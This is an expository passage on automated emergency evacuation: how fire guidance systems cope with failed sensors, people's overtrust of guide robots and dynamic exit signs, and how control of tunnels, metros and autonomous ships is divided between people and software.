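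Wang, Tam and colleagues (2020) tested how well a program called P-Flash could predict flashover from heat detectors in several rooms after detectors fail. They trained it on simulated fires and cut off each detector's data at 150 °C, so P-Flash had to rely on the trend before the cut-off and on detectors in neighbouring rooms. Its performance was about 83% for current flashover and 82% for future flashover. Firefighters could find these predictions useful as warnings, but if the figures mean simple accuracy, about one prediction in six is wrong, which is far too many for a system that tolerates a 1% risk.

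Position data can also be wrong, and in a building, a 10-metre error can record a person on the wrong side of a fire door. *Directional Navigation Improves Opportunistic Communication for Emergencies* compared the outcomes of a simulated evacuation using exact positions with those using positions with errors of up to 2 metres and up to 10 metres.

Smoke also hides people from cameras. If a camera's count drops from 40 to 5, either 35 people have left or smoke has hidden them. Software that assumes they left may send more people into a full corridor. Counters at the doors would help, because if 40 people went in and only 5 came out, 35 are still inside. Some research avoids the problem. In *An effective control of large systems of active particles*, Klepach, Nuzhin and colleagues (2025) train a simulated robot to lead people out of a dark or smoky room, but they give it everyone's exact coordinates.

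The network that carries the data can fail as well. *Routing Diverse Crowds in Emergency with Dynamic Grouping* (2014) cites experiments in which phones passed emergency messages directly to each other and kept working fairly well despite network failures, although attackers could use their phones to spread false messages. *Assistive Mobile Application for Fire Emergency Evacuation of Visually Impaired People* describes a design in which the phone calculates the route itself, so it can keep working without the building's network. The phone still needs hazard reports from the building's sensors and gets its position from Wi-Fi and Bluetooth beacons, so a power cut could leave it calculating routes from old information.

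Desmet and Gelenbe argue against relying on phones because people may not have the right app or enough battery, and because looking at a screen in a crowded, smoky space is dangerous.

### When directions reverse

Guidance changes the crowding it is based on. Suppose two staircases are equally good and the system's counts are 20 seconds old. The system detects a queue at the left staircase and directs everyone to the right. By the time the counts show a queue on the right, more people are on their way there, and the signs switch back. Desmet and Gelenbe warn that in extreme cases people could walk back and forth following contradictory directions.

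The danger of reversing a sign depends on how far people have gone. In the two-exit example, someone who turns back t seconds after setting off for A needs 2t + 100 seconds in total. With a limit of 180 seconds, turning back works only in the first 40 seconds. If the sign reverses after 50 seconds, a person who obeys needs 200 seconds and dies, even if the warning was false and exit A was open 10 seconds ahead. At that point, they should carry on even if A is probably blocked, because turning back is certain to fail.

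When sensor failures leave the system unsure whether exit A is usable, signs near the start of the route should immediately send people to exit B. Signs close to A should keep sending people to A unless another exit is near. If people turning back meet others still going forward in a narrow corridor, everyone takes longer to get out.

Bi and Gelenbe describe ways to reduce reversals in directions, such as changing a sign only with a certain probability or only when the new route is better by a minimum amount. For people with phones, they tested a rule that accepts a new route only after the person has passed a set number of nodes. In simulations with 120 evacuees, the most people survived when that number was three. With one or two, contradictory advice temporarily trapped some people, and with more than three, people followed outdated routes.

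The phone still drops a route at once if the fire has reached any part of it. Bi and Gelenbe warn that this can be too late, because the person may already be near the fire with no time to change. A fixed delay before each change can also leave people too little time. Designers can safely delay a change that would only shorten a queue, but when a fire is confirmed on the route, everyone who still has time to turn back needs to respond immediately.

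### Choosing a route after the data stop

The simplest response to lost data is to keep showing the last reliable route. This avoids a reversal and works well if the interruption is brief or unrelated to the fire. The route becomes dangerous as the fire spreads, so it needs an expiry time. Suppose the last good readings put the fire 45 metres from the route to exit A, and the fastest it could plausibly spread is 0.5 metres a second. The fire would take at least 90 seconds to reach the route and the walk takes 60, so the signs can keep sending people to A for another 30 seconds. The safety kernel uses the same worst-case reasoning for a car that loses sight of an obstacle. This reasoning fails if the last reading was wrong or a second fire has started.

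Another response is to choose the route that is least bad across all possible fires. Suppose exit B is no longer certain to be open, and the building has a third exit, C, which is 150 seconds away and far from any likely fire. The table gives the total time in seconds.

| Exit | Both A and B open | A blocked | B blocked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 220 | 60 | 220 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 260 | 260 |
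| C | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Exit C is the slowest if nothing is blocked, but it is the only one that always gets people out within 180 seconds. If two people can pass through it each second, however, only 60 can get out between 150 and 180 seconds. If all 100 people in the building used it, the last would leave at 200 seconds. So the system would have to send 40 of them to A or B. If it divided them between the two, a single blocked exit would not trap all 40.

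This method's answer depends on which possible fires designers list. A list that is too short leaves out the real fire, but if it includes every imaginable fire, no route is safe in all of them. *A Framework for an Intelligent and Personalized Fire Evacuation Management System* suggests replacing a lost sensor's readings with simulated data. That could help build the list, but a single simulation would hide the uncertainty because it describes only one possible fire. The paper's design is meant for the early stages of a fire and assumes that some sensors still work.

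Dynamic signs can also revert to the directions that fixed signs would show. These directions need no data, match the building's evacuation plan and do not change again. They make sense when the system has no information about where the fire is, because any change of direction would be a guess. They are a poor choice if the last good readings showed fire on the fixed route. Fixed routes can also cause avoidable queues. Desmet and Gelenbe note that designers plan them for a full building, but a half-empty theatre may have most of its audience near a few exits.

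A blank sign can be better than an arrow based on bad data, because people may see or smell smoke that the system has missed. But a blank sign gives no help to visitors who cannot see an exit, and many of them may choose the same exit. If the system knows that an exit is blocked, a sign can instead mark it as unusable. NFPA Journal (2023) reports that participants in a British trial wanted such a warning to come with a direction to a usable exit.

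A reasonable order is to keep the last reliable route until it expires, then use the least bad route, and return to the fixed directions if the software cannot narrow down where the fire might be. This order is based on the examples rather than on a trial in a real building. All the signs along a route also have to switch together. If the sign at a junction still points left after the next one has gone back to pointing right, people will walk back and forth between the two.

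## Whether people follow signs and robots in an emergency

In Desmet and Gelenbe's simulations, evacuees always obeyed the signs. Real people may miss a sign, follow the crowd or obey a direction that leads them into danger. Designers therefore need to know how many people will follow good guidance and how many will follow bad guidance.

### The Georgia Tech experiment

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot after seeing it fail. They report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

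Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", that led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered it. On some of the trips where it guided badly, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The researchers had told volunteers that they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* A bad trip was therefore direct evidence about the ability that would matter in the emergency.

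The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing with two white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left the way they came in, through a doorway with exit signs.

In smaller follow-up studies, the researchers made the robot's failings more obvious. With several volunteers, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. With others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture. Most of the people it directed there did not leave the way they had come.

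That result includes people who stayed where they were, as well as those who followed the robot. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for more instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the smaller studies did.

All 26 participants followed the robot, so the share of people who would ignore it in the same conditions is probably no higher than 11%. Among people who had seen it navigate badly, the limit is 21%, based on 13 participants. Most people would follow even at these limits, so the small sample is not the study's main weakness.

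The volunteers' beliefs are harder to determine. Most were college students who had agreed to take part in a study of a guide robot. A frightened volunteer might have trusted the robot to lead the way out, but one who suspected that the smoke was fake might have followed because that seemed to be the task. Both would count as followers. The smoke also filled the hallway that led back to the entrance, so heading the other way was reasonable even without a robot. All 26 people had a robot, so the experiment can't show what they would have done alone. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people had no reason to go there except that the robot's arms pointed to it, but only a few people faced that choice.

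The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

### Later experiments with robots

Alan Wagner, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, continued this work at Pennsylvania State University. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a study there in which a robot led each participant to a cubicle to read an article. Four minutes later, an experimenter set off smoke alarms without warning. The robot, which a person again steered remotely, gestured towards an unfamiliar exit further away than the entrance. In the trials where one robot led one person, 12 of 14 people followed it.

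*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that the full study had 112 participants in several conditions, some alone and some in groups, and that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage doesn't match any whole number of people out of 112, but it does match 101 out of 106, so the researchers probably left out a few runs.

This result repeats the high compliance at Georgia Tech with a larger sample, but it is weaker evidence of overtrust because both exits had signs and nothing suggested that the robot's exit was dangerous. People who followed the robot had no reason to expect anything worse than a longer walk.

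People ignored robots much more often in Nayyar and Wagner's online simulation with 480 participants, described in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. A robot first led each participant to a virtual meeting room, either directly or by a needless figure-of-eight route. An emergency message and a 40-second countdown then appeared on the screen. In some versions one robot led the way to an exit, and in others a chain of stationary robots pointed towards it. Half of the participants also saw a crowd run the other way. The two exits were equally far away.

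| Share who followed the robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot leads after a mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this simulation and the staged fire. If 60% of people would follow a robot after it made a mistake, the probability that all 13 participants would do so is about one in 770. But the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The online participants sat at home, faced no smoke and saw the robot only on a screen. Few people in the physical study ignored the robots, and using several robots shortened the evacuation, so pointing also seems to work better in person.

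The effect of the crowd may matter more in a real fire, where most people are not alone. A crowd can protect people from a faulty robot by leading them elsewhere, but it can also spread the robot's mistake if the first few people follow the robot and the rest follow them. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) had results only from a simulation, in which most people followed the crowd. It lists plans for physical tests of the crowd's influence, with actors who ignore the robot's directions, and of a robot that changes its directions partway.

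Virtual reality is a compromise between a website and a staged fire. A convincing emergency is hard to stage safely and with an ethics board's approval. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues instead have a robot show participants round a university building in virtual reality. The robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Participants then hear gunshots and see people escape through nearby exits, while the robot recommends hiding and later tries to lead participants towards a distant exit near the gunman.

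This design addresses two weaknesses of the Georgia Tech experiment. In a comparison group, the robot powers down when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. The robot also reminds participants before the emergency that they may leave it and use any exit, so they have less reason to think the task requires following it. Holbrook and colleagues write that participants take the shooting seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical studies. They don't report how often participants followed the robot, and they call their analysis exploratory, so the paper is better evidence for the method than for the extent of overtrust.

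Researchers have also begun to study robots that are simply in evacuees' way. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) is about how several robots should yield to evacuees. The medicine robot would face this problem if it stopped in an escape route.

In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) says his group's work shows that people tend to overtrust robots. This fits the staged fire but is too broad for the group's online results. When a crowd ran the other way from a robot that had made a mistake, 88% of people online did not follow the robot.

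### Fixed, flashing and crossed-out signs

Signs fail more often because people don't notice them than because people notice them and don't follow them. Ed Galea's group at the University of Greenwich tested standard exit signs in a laboratory evacuation. *Exploring the potential effectiveness* reports that about 38% of people noticed the sign, and 97% of those followed it. Galea told CFPA Europe, a fire-protection organisation, that people see exit signs every day without using them, so the brain gradually stops registering them.

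The group then added a flashing green arrow that lights up only when an alarm sounds. In the same laboratory conditions, 77% of people noticed the new sign, and all of them followed it. The share who noticed and followed a sign roughly doubled, from 37% to 77%, almost entirely because more people noticed it. University Alliance's *transformative knowledge bringing the humble emergency exit sign into the 21st century* (2016) reports that people who missed the sign took three times as long to choose a route, though they may have been slower for other reasons too, such as being less observant.

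An arrow cannot show that an exit has become unsafe. In *An International Survey and Full-Scale Evacuation Trial*, Galea, Xie and colleagues showed 613 people four ways of crossing out an exit sign and asked what each one meant. People understood a large red cross over the whole sign best, with 92% of answers correct, and a small cross over the running figure worst, with 58%, partly because some thought it meant "do not run". A few people thought even the large cross meant that the sign was out of order or that they should stay in the building. About half of the respondents were fire professionals, but the others understood the large cross equally well.

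Galea, Xie and colleagues tested the signs on a 38-metre platform at Sant Cugat station in Barcelona, with four exits and no staff to help. In the trials with dynamic signs, the aim was to send everyone to the exit at one end. The table shows the results from their paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*. The figures for dynamic signs leave out people who were already closest to the intended exit.

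| Trial | Signs | Voice message | Left by their nearest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Fixed signs | Use your nearest exit | 99% |
| June 2013 | Crosses at three exits, green arrow at the fourth | Use your nearest exit | 57% |
| May 2014 | Crosses and arrows together | Use your nearest exit | 51% |
| June 2014 | Crosses and arrows together | Leave immediately | 42% |
| June 2014, all starting at the far end | Crosses and arrows together | Leave immediately | 34% |

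In the first trial, cameras recorded only 5% of people looking up at the signs. In the second, some people close to a crossed-out exit could not see the green arrow at the far end of the platform and used that exit anyway. In response, the researchers added an arrow towards the usable exit beside each cross. They also removed the voice message's instruction to use the nearest exit, because it contradicted the signs.

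Changing the message appears to have redirected another 9% of people. However, a difference that large between two groups of about 109 would arise by chance roughly one time in six, and people in a crowd copy each other, which makes chance differences larger. The drop from 99% to 57% is much more convincing. The last trial also shows that people can follow a chain of signs. Of the 64 people who started at the far end, 22 left by the first exit, and the other 42 all walked past the next two exits to the intended one.

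Some people started right beside an exit, with the signs above their heads, and had little chance to read them, so the researchers think the results for people spread along the platform are conservative. However, participants knew they were in a trial and saw no smoke to contradict the arrows, so they may have complied more than people would in a real fire. The signs were always correct within the scenario, so the trials measure attention and compliance but cannot show whether people would trust the signs too much. Even in the best trial, about a third of people walked through a door marked with a red cross, so a system that calculates routes has to allow for many people not following them.

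### Whether guidance should reveal doubt

The Georgia Tech team concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor). No designer can guarantee perfect performance, so designers need to decide how and when a robot should tell people it is malfunctioning.

Telling people about a fault in advance may not be enough. The volunteers who knew the robot had broken down were told before the alarm, and people still followed it once it lit up and pointed. They may have assumed that somebody had fixed it. Timing also matters when a robot tries to regain trust. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, an apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust if the robot offered it when it next asked people to follow, but not if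 it did so right after its mistake. If warnings work the same way, they need to appear at the junction where people choose a route.

The evidence is strongest for giving a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used the same simulation with a robot that had made a mistake and a crowd running the other way. About 60 people saw each message.

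| Message on the robot | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from the earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot? | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than no message, and only the last did significantly better than the bare request. However, the two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive reason gave people no grounds for choosing the robot's exit. A guidance system with a wrong estimate of its own position could give the same reason just as persuasively. The experiment shows that reasons increase compliance, but not that they help people tell good advice from bad.

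Long explanations also slow people down. In a second experiment with 120 people, a five-sentence message persuaded no more people than a short one and added 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. The delay is nearly a fifth of the 40 seconds participants had in the earlier simulation.

All of those messages were phrased as questions about whether people would like to follow, not as confident instructions. Nayyar and colleagues note that emergency personnel learn to avoid conversation because it slows people down and reduces compliance. A green arrow beside a red cross is closer to an instruction, and it redirected up to 66% of people in Barcelona. The settings were too different to compare that figure directly with the robot's 44%.

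None of these evacuation experiments tested the effect of stating a confidence level. The supervisors of the simulated doughnut truck used confidence reports well without taking longer to decide, but they judged dozens of deliveries and could refuse to send the truck, whereas an evacuee decides once, without practice. "70% sure" is also of little use without a figure for the other exit, and if the software has both figures, it can compare them and show an arrow.

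Referring people to staff could put them in touch with someone who has better information, such as a guard who can see the stairs. But Galea's group points out that staff cannot be everywhere and may not reach people quickly enough. If each answer takes ten seconds, one guard can advise only six people a minute one at a time. Some people may wait for someone to come, like the two volunteers who stayed beside the robot at Georgia Tech. It is usually better for the system to alert staff and let them announce a direction to everyone than to send evacuees looking for them.

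An invented example shows when it helps for a system to warn that it may be wrong. One of two exits is blocked, and the system directs 100 people to the exit it estimates is open. If the instruction is confident, 90 follow it whether it is right or wrong. If the system warns that it may be wrong and the air is clear, people look for themselves, so 80 follow when it is right but only 40 when it is wrong. If it gives the same warning in thick smoke, people can't check, so 80 follow either way. The table gives the average number who head for the usable exit.

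| Chance that the system is right | Confident instruction | Doubt admitted, clear air | Doubt admitted, thick smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86 | 79 | 77 |
| 70% | 66 | 74 | 62 |

In clear air, the system does better to admit doubt when its chance of being right is below about 83%. Hesitation reduces the benefit. When the chance is 70%, the benefit disappears if the delay stops more than 8 out of 100 people from getting out in time. In smoke, admitting doubt only makes fewer people follow the system, because they have no better information than it does.

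Supporters of disclosure can reply that a system can rarely calculate its true chance of being right. If a fire damages the sensors, the system may put that chance at 95% when 70% would be justified, and then give a confident instruction when expressing doubt would have helped. People also have a reasonable claim to know that an instruction their lives depend on may be wrong. Opponents can reply that people would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every sign, and that smoke, a common reason for doubt, also makes it hard for evacuees to check whether an instruction is right.

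The message could instead include a way to recognise that it is wrong, without giving a probability. An example is "Use the left stairs. If you see smoke there, use the right stairs." This gives a clear direction, is short enough to read while walking, and gives someone who sees no smoke no reason to hesitate. But it works only if people can recognise the danger while they still have time to turn back, and none of these experiments tested such a message.

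## Dividing the work of evacuating tunnels, stations and ships

In the Barcelona platform trials, researchers decided in advance where the signs should send people. In a real fire, an operator or software has to make that choice, and in a tunnel, metro or ship there are other decisions to make as well. Vehicles keep arriving until someone stops them, and fans that clear smoke from one group of people can blow it over another. The control room monitors all this with cameras and sensors, but the fire may prevent them from showing what is happening.

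Exits are also far apart. If a tunnel has an exit every 500 metres and fire blocks the nearest one, a person at that exit has to walk 500 metres to the next, which takes about seven minutes at 1.2 metres a second. An air current of 3 metres a second carries smoke the same distance in less than three minutes.

### A tunnel fire from alarm to escape

The level of automation in a tunnel depends on its length, its traffic and how quickly firefighters can reach it. The table shows a typical division of work in a tunnel with a staffed control room, and a reasonable default for each step if nobody answers in time.

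| Decision | Who usually makes it | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Operator, by camera, or a patrol on site | Treat the alarm as real |
| Stop traffic | Operator, with one command | Red lights and barriers at every entrance |
| Set the ventilation | Software proposes a plan for the fire's location, and the operator can change it | Run the proposed plan |
| Announce | Operator, live or with a recording | Recorded instruction to leave |
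| Open escape routes | People push the doors open themselves | Doors stay unlocked and their lights come on |

Some tunnels have nobody on watch to confirm an alarm. Quatre (2012) writes in *Road tunnel safety* that such a tunnel must have automatic fire detection if it needs different ventilation for a fire than for heavy pollution. The detection system has to start the fire ventilation itself and alert the service on duty. If the same ventilation suits both, rising pollution readings would presumably start it anyway.

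In a staffed tunnel, designers can add a timer. An alarm puts the nearest camera's picture on the operator's screen, and the emergency plan starts after, say, 60 seconds unless the operator cancels it. This is the timed veto from Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It protects people in the tunnel if the operator is on the phone or away from the desk, but if the screen shows only grey, the operator has no good grounds for cancelling or confirming.

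False alarms make operators quick to cancel alarms. Suppose software that searches camera images for smoke raises ten false alarms a day, and the tunnel has a real fire every two months. The operator then sees about 600 false alarms for each real one. If a heat detector must also trigger before the alarm sounds, most of the false alarms disappear, but a real fire has longer to grow first.

The same arithmetic applies to evaluating artificial intelligence in control rooms. Suppose a new camera system detects smoke 40 seconds earlier than a heat detector, but its false alarms have made operators more doubtful, so they take 30 seconds longer to check each alarm. The operator then decides only 10 seconds sooner. A trial therefore has to time the operator's decision as well as the alarm, and count false alarms over weeks of ordinary traffic. Simulator results can't replace that count, because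 participants expect a fire within the hour, whereas a real operator may work for months without one.

The timer can differ between steps. Suppose ten vehicles a minute enter a two-way tunnel at each end. If the entrance lights stay green during a 60-second check, 20 more vehicles drive in. If the lights turn red with the alarm and the operator cancels the alarm after the check, those 20 vehicles wait half a minute each on average. Stopping traffic at once is better, unless it happens so often that drivers start to ignore the lights.

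Telling people to leave their cars needs more care, because a false instruction puts them on foot in a road tunnel. The software should stop the traffic before it plays the message. People may have their car windows closed, so many tunnels can break into radio broadcasts as well as use loudspeakers. Even then, some people will miss the instruction or ignore it. Escape doors should open without a decision by the operator or the software, because remote unlocking adds a way to fail and protects nobody in a fire.

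### Where to send the smoke

Ventilation is the hardest of these decisions because the right setting depends on where the people are. If traffic runs one way and moves freely, vehicles ahead of the fire can drive out, while those behind it are stuck. Fans can then blow the smoke in the direction of traffic, away from the stopped vehicles. But if traffic is jammed ahead of the fire, the same setting sends smoke over the people there.

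Two-way traffic leaves people on both sides of the fire. Hot smoke rises and can stay under the ceiling for some minutes, with breathable air beneath it, but a strong air current mixes the two. Early on, the aim is therefore to keep the air near the fire almost still and draw the smoke out through openings in the ceiling.

Suppose a tunnel has a cross-section of 50 square metres and its extractors remove 150 cubic metres of air a second directly above the fire. If air flows towards the fire at 1.5 metres a second from each side, the extractors remove all of it and the smoke stays near the fire. If wind drives air in from one end at 4 metres a second, 200 cubic metres reach the fire each second. The extractors remove 150 and the other 50 continue past the fire, carrying smoke down the tunnel at 1 metre a second.

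An operator would struggle to balance these flows by hand with dozens of fans, so the task suits software. *Fire Risk in Tunnel* (Casalé, 2003) describes automated ventilation control for the refurbished Mont Blanc tunnel between France and Italy. The control rules follow recommendations from the international road association PIARC, which separate an evacuation phase from a later firefighting phase. In the later phase, a steady air current in one direction can give firefighters a clear approach.

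A person should decide when to move from one phase to the other, because the decision depends on whether everyone has left the side that will fill with smoke. If neither the counters at the escape doors nor the crews on site can account for everyone, the evacuation setting should stay on. An automatic switch after a fixed time would endanger anyone still walking out.

The software also needs the fire's location and the air speed. If it places the fire 200 metres from its true position, it opens the wrong extractors and pulls smoke along the tunnel towards them. An air-speed sensor may also fail in hot smoke, so the controller should rely on sensors further away and compare their readings.

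### The Mont Blanc tunnel fire

France and Italy built the Mont Blanc tunnel jointly, according to the French official report on vie-publique.fr. In 1999 each country still ran its half of the 11.6-kilometre tunnel from its own control room. On 24 March a truck from France carrying flour and margarine caught fire and stopped near the middle. The fire killed 39 people, all on the French side of the truck.

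Written procedures called for operators to run the smoke extractors at maximum capacity, according to The Irish Times' *Supervisors `fanned' fire*, which quotes the final report of the Franco-Italian inquiry. Supervisors on the Italian side blew in fresh air instead, and the inquiry concluded that this "only contributed to making matters worse".

Fresh air is the everyday remedy for exhaust fumes, but in this fire the extra air that fans blew into the Italian half of the tunnel strengthened the natural current, which already ran from Italy towards France. That current carried smoke towards the people trapped behind the truck and fed the fire with oxygen.

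The case for automating the first ventilation setting is strong here because the correct response was known in advance and written down, so software could have applied it as soon as someone confirmed a fire. Automation would also have kept a person under pressure from falling back on the everyday remedy. It might not have saved everyone, since the fire grew very quickly and, according to the inquiry, the fresh air worsened a situation that was already bad.

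Automating one control room would also have left the other able to counteract it. The two halves of the tunnel shared the same air, so the person or program that sets the ventilation needs authority over the whole tunnel. The tunnel reopened in 2002 under a single operating body.

An operator should still be able to change the automatic setting, since the software may have the wrong location for the fire. The software could guard against mistakes by showing what the change will do before it takes effect, such as "smoke will move towards France, where 30 vehicles have stopped". The operator can read this in a few seconds and see the conflict, much as most of the robot operators at ISAE did when they read the plain message about the battery.

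### The Daegu subway fire

At Mont Blanc, the control room operators had the means to act but used them badly. In Daegu, South Korea, the driver and the control centre staff each had part of the information and waited for the other.

On 18 February 2003 a man set fire to a train standing at Jungangno station. The train's doors were open, and many passengers got out. A few minutes later a second train pulled in on the opposite track. The control centre had told the second train's driver that there was a fire at the station and to proceed with care. The flames spread to the second train, and the power failed before it could leave.

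The driver kept the doors closed against the smoke and consulted the control centre while passengers waited in their seats. When he fled, he took the master key, and removing it cut the power to the doors. The fire killed 192 people, most of them from the second train.

Letting the second train in was the most harmful decision, and it is the easiest to automate. Suppose a train is 600 metres from the platform, travelling at 15 metres a second, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs about 113 metres to stop, so the control centre has about 32 seconds to order it to stop short of the platform. A dispatcher who first phones the station to ask what is burning may run out of time. If a fire alarm at a station automatically held approaching trains, a false alarm would delay passengers by a minute or two, and the dispatcher could release the trains after checking.

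Holding a train is not always safe, because the train may be on fire or have another one close behind it. If a train is too near the station to stop before reaching it, running through without opening the doors might be safer. The software therefore has to choose the rule based on the train's position and condition, before anyone has had time to discuss it.

Once the second train had stopped, the driver had better grounds than the control centre for ordering people out, because he could see and smell the smoke while the centre was working from reports. He needed the authority to give that order without asking. Passengers needed a door release that they could find in the dark and that worked without his key, in case he fled, collapsed or made the wrong decision.

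### Trains with no driver

A driverless metro train may have no staff aboard, so no staff member can see conditions up close. If the link is working, the control centre can talk to passengers through loudspeakers and intercoms and watch them on cameras. If the link fails, the train has to follow a sensible rule without a reply from the centre.

The usual rule for a fire aboard a train is to continue to the next station. If a passenger pulls an emergency handle between stations, the train commonly keeps going and opens its doors at the platform, while an operator speaks to the passenger. An example with invented figures shows why. A train carries 600 people and is 90 seconds from the next platform. At the platform, 24 doors each let out one person a second, so everyone is off 25 seconds after the train stops, or 115 seconds from now. In the tunnel, passengers have to leave in single file along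 a narrow walkway. At one person a second that takes 600 seconds, plus 60 seconds to cut the track power and stop other trains, for a total of 660 seconds.

The danger in continuing is that the fire may disable the train on the way. If it stalls just short of the platform, the evacuation takes 750 seconds. To minimize the average evacuation time, the train should still continue unless the chance of stalling is above 86%. But if people can survive aboard for only 700 seconds, stopping at once would get everyone out, while a stall near the platform would leave about 50 people on board. If they can survive for only five minutes, stopping at once cannot save them all, and continuing to the station gives them a better chance. The train's software would need to estimate both times from a few smoke and heat detectors, so a fixed rule to continue is more dependable in most fires.

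The rule needs an exception for a station that is on fire, as in Daegu. The control centre can then hold the train, send it through without stopping or reverse it to the previous platform. Reversing requires clear track behind the train, which is a reason to keep later trains well back as soon as the alarm sounds.

The control centre has to cut track power before anyone steps down beside the live rail, but the train can't reach a platform once the power is off. The centre should therefore cut it only after giving up on moving the train. Lights, intercoms and door releases need batteries so that they keep working without track power.

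Releasing the doors remotely involves a similar trade-off, since doing it too early can put people in front of another train and waiting too long can trap them. Passengers may also decide for themselves, as in July 2014, when people on stalled driverless trains in Vancouver forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. A control centre that wants passengers to stay aboard has to tell them why quickly. If an operator has not spoken within a minute or so, a recorded message is better than silence, but it should not tell people to stay when the train's detectors show smoke in the carriage.

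### The code for autonomous ships

Leaving a ship is often more dangerous than staying aboard, so the crew fights the fire or flooding first, and the master (the person in command) orders people into the lifeboats only if that fails. Remote and automated control complicate this decision because the person in command may be ashore.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. It took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026). IMO plans to develop a binding version in 2028 and adopt it by July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026). Until then, member countries can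 try out the non-mandatory code.

The code applies to cargo ships, so it does not cover the evacuation of a ferry or a cruise ship. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), allows the master to work from a remote operations centre, but the master should be physically on board if any crew or other persons are, which keeps the decision to evacuate on the ship. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.

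The text describes three stages beyond normal operation. Each automated system on the ship has its own operational design domain, as an automated car does, and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope", the conditions in which it can operate safely. If one system leaves its domain but the ship stays within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and can continue. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined and risk-assessed in advance. If it deviates beyond the fallback state, contingency plans begin.

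A later chapter uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, which sounds more like the degraded state. The difference matters at sea because a ship in a degraded state may continue its voyage, while one in a fallback state should be avoiding harm until it is back within its operating envelope.

IMO wants a ship to have more than one independent fallback available at any time if the risk warrants it. Suppose a ship's only fallback is to hold its position by satellite navigation. Spoofed signals could push it out of its envelope and also make it drift while its computers show it standing still. Anchoring in shallow water, or steering slowly clear of traffic by radar, would not depend on those signals. The risk assessment should also cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

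The code also covers the failure of the remote centre. If a security incident cuts communication, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure contact returns. If an attacker gets into the centre, there should be a separate way to shut off its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state unless another location, which can be the ship itself, can take control.

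People who manage the ship should be able to override the automation. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. Independence guards against a fault that disables both the navigation software and the button that stops it. When an emergency alarm goes off, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

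One centre may run several ships, which raises the problem that robotaxi operators faced in San Francisco. Under the code, each country that registers one of the ships approves the centre's staffing, taking into account fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing that approval. Workstations that show alerts for several ships should sort the alerts by ship and be able to pass some to another workstation. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. The code specifies only a "sufficient" number of operators to cover the watches, so the approving countries decide how many a centre needs when a storm or network failure affects all its ships at once.

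Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the automation, and should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation first. Bainbridge's argument about skill and attention suggests that staying prepared is hard. The code partly addresses this with watch duties that keep people attentive, and with training and emergency drills that include the remote centre. But a ship at 12 knots travels almost 2 kilometres in the five minutes an operator might need to understand what has happened. There is usually room for that in open water, though in the approach to a harbour the ship's fallback has to keep it clear of other vessels until the operator is ready.
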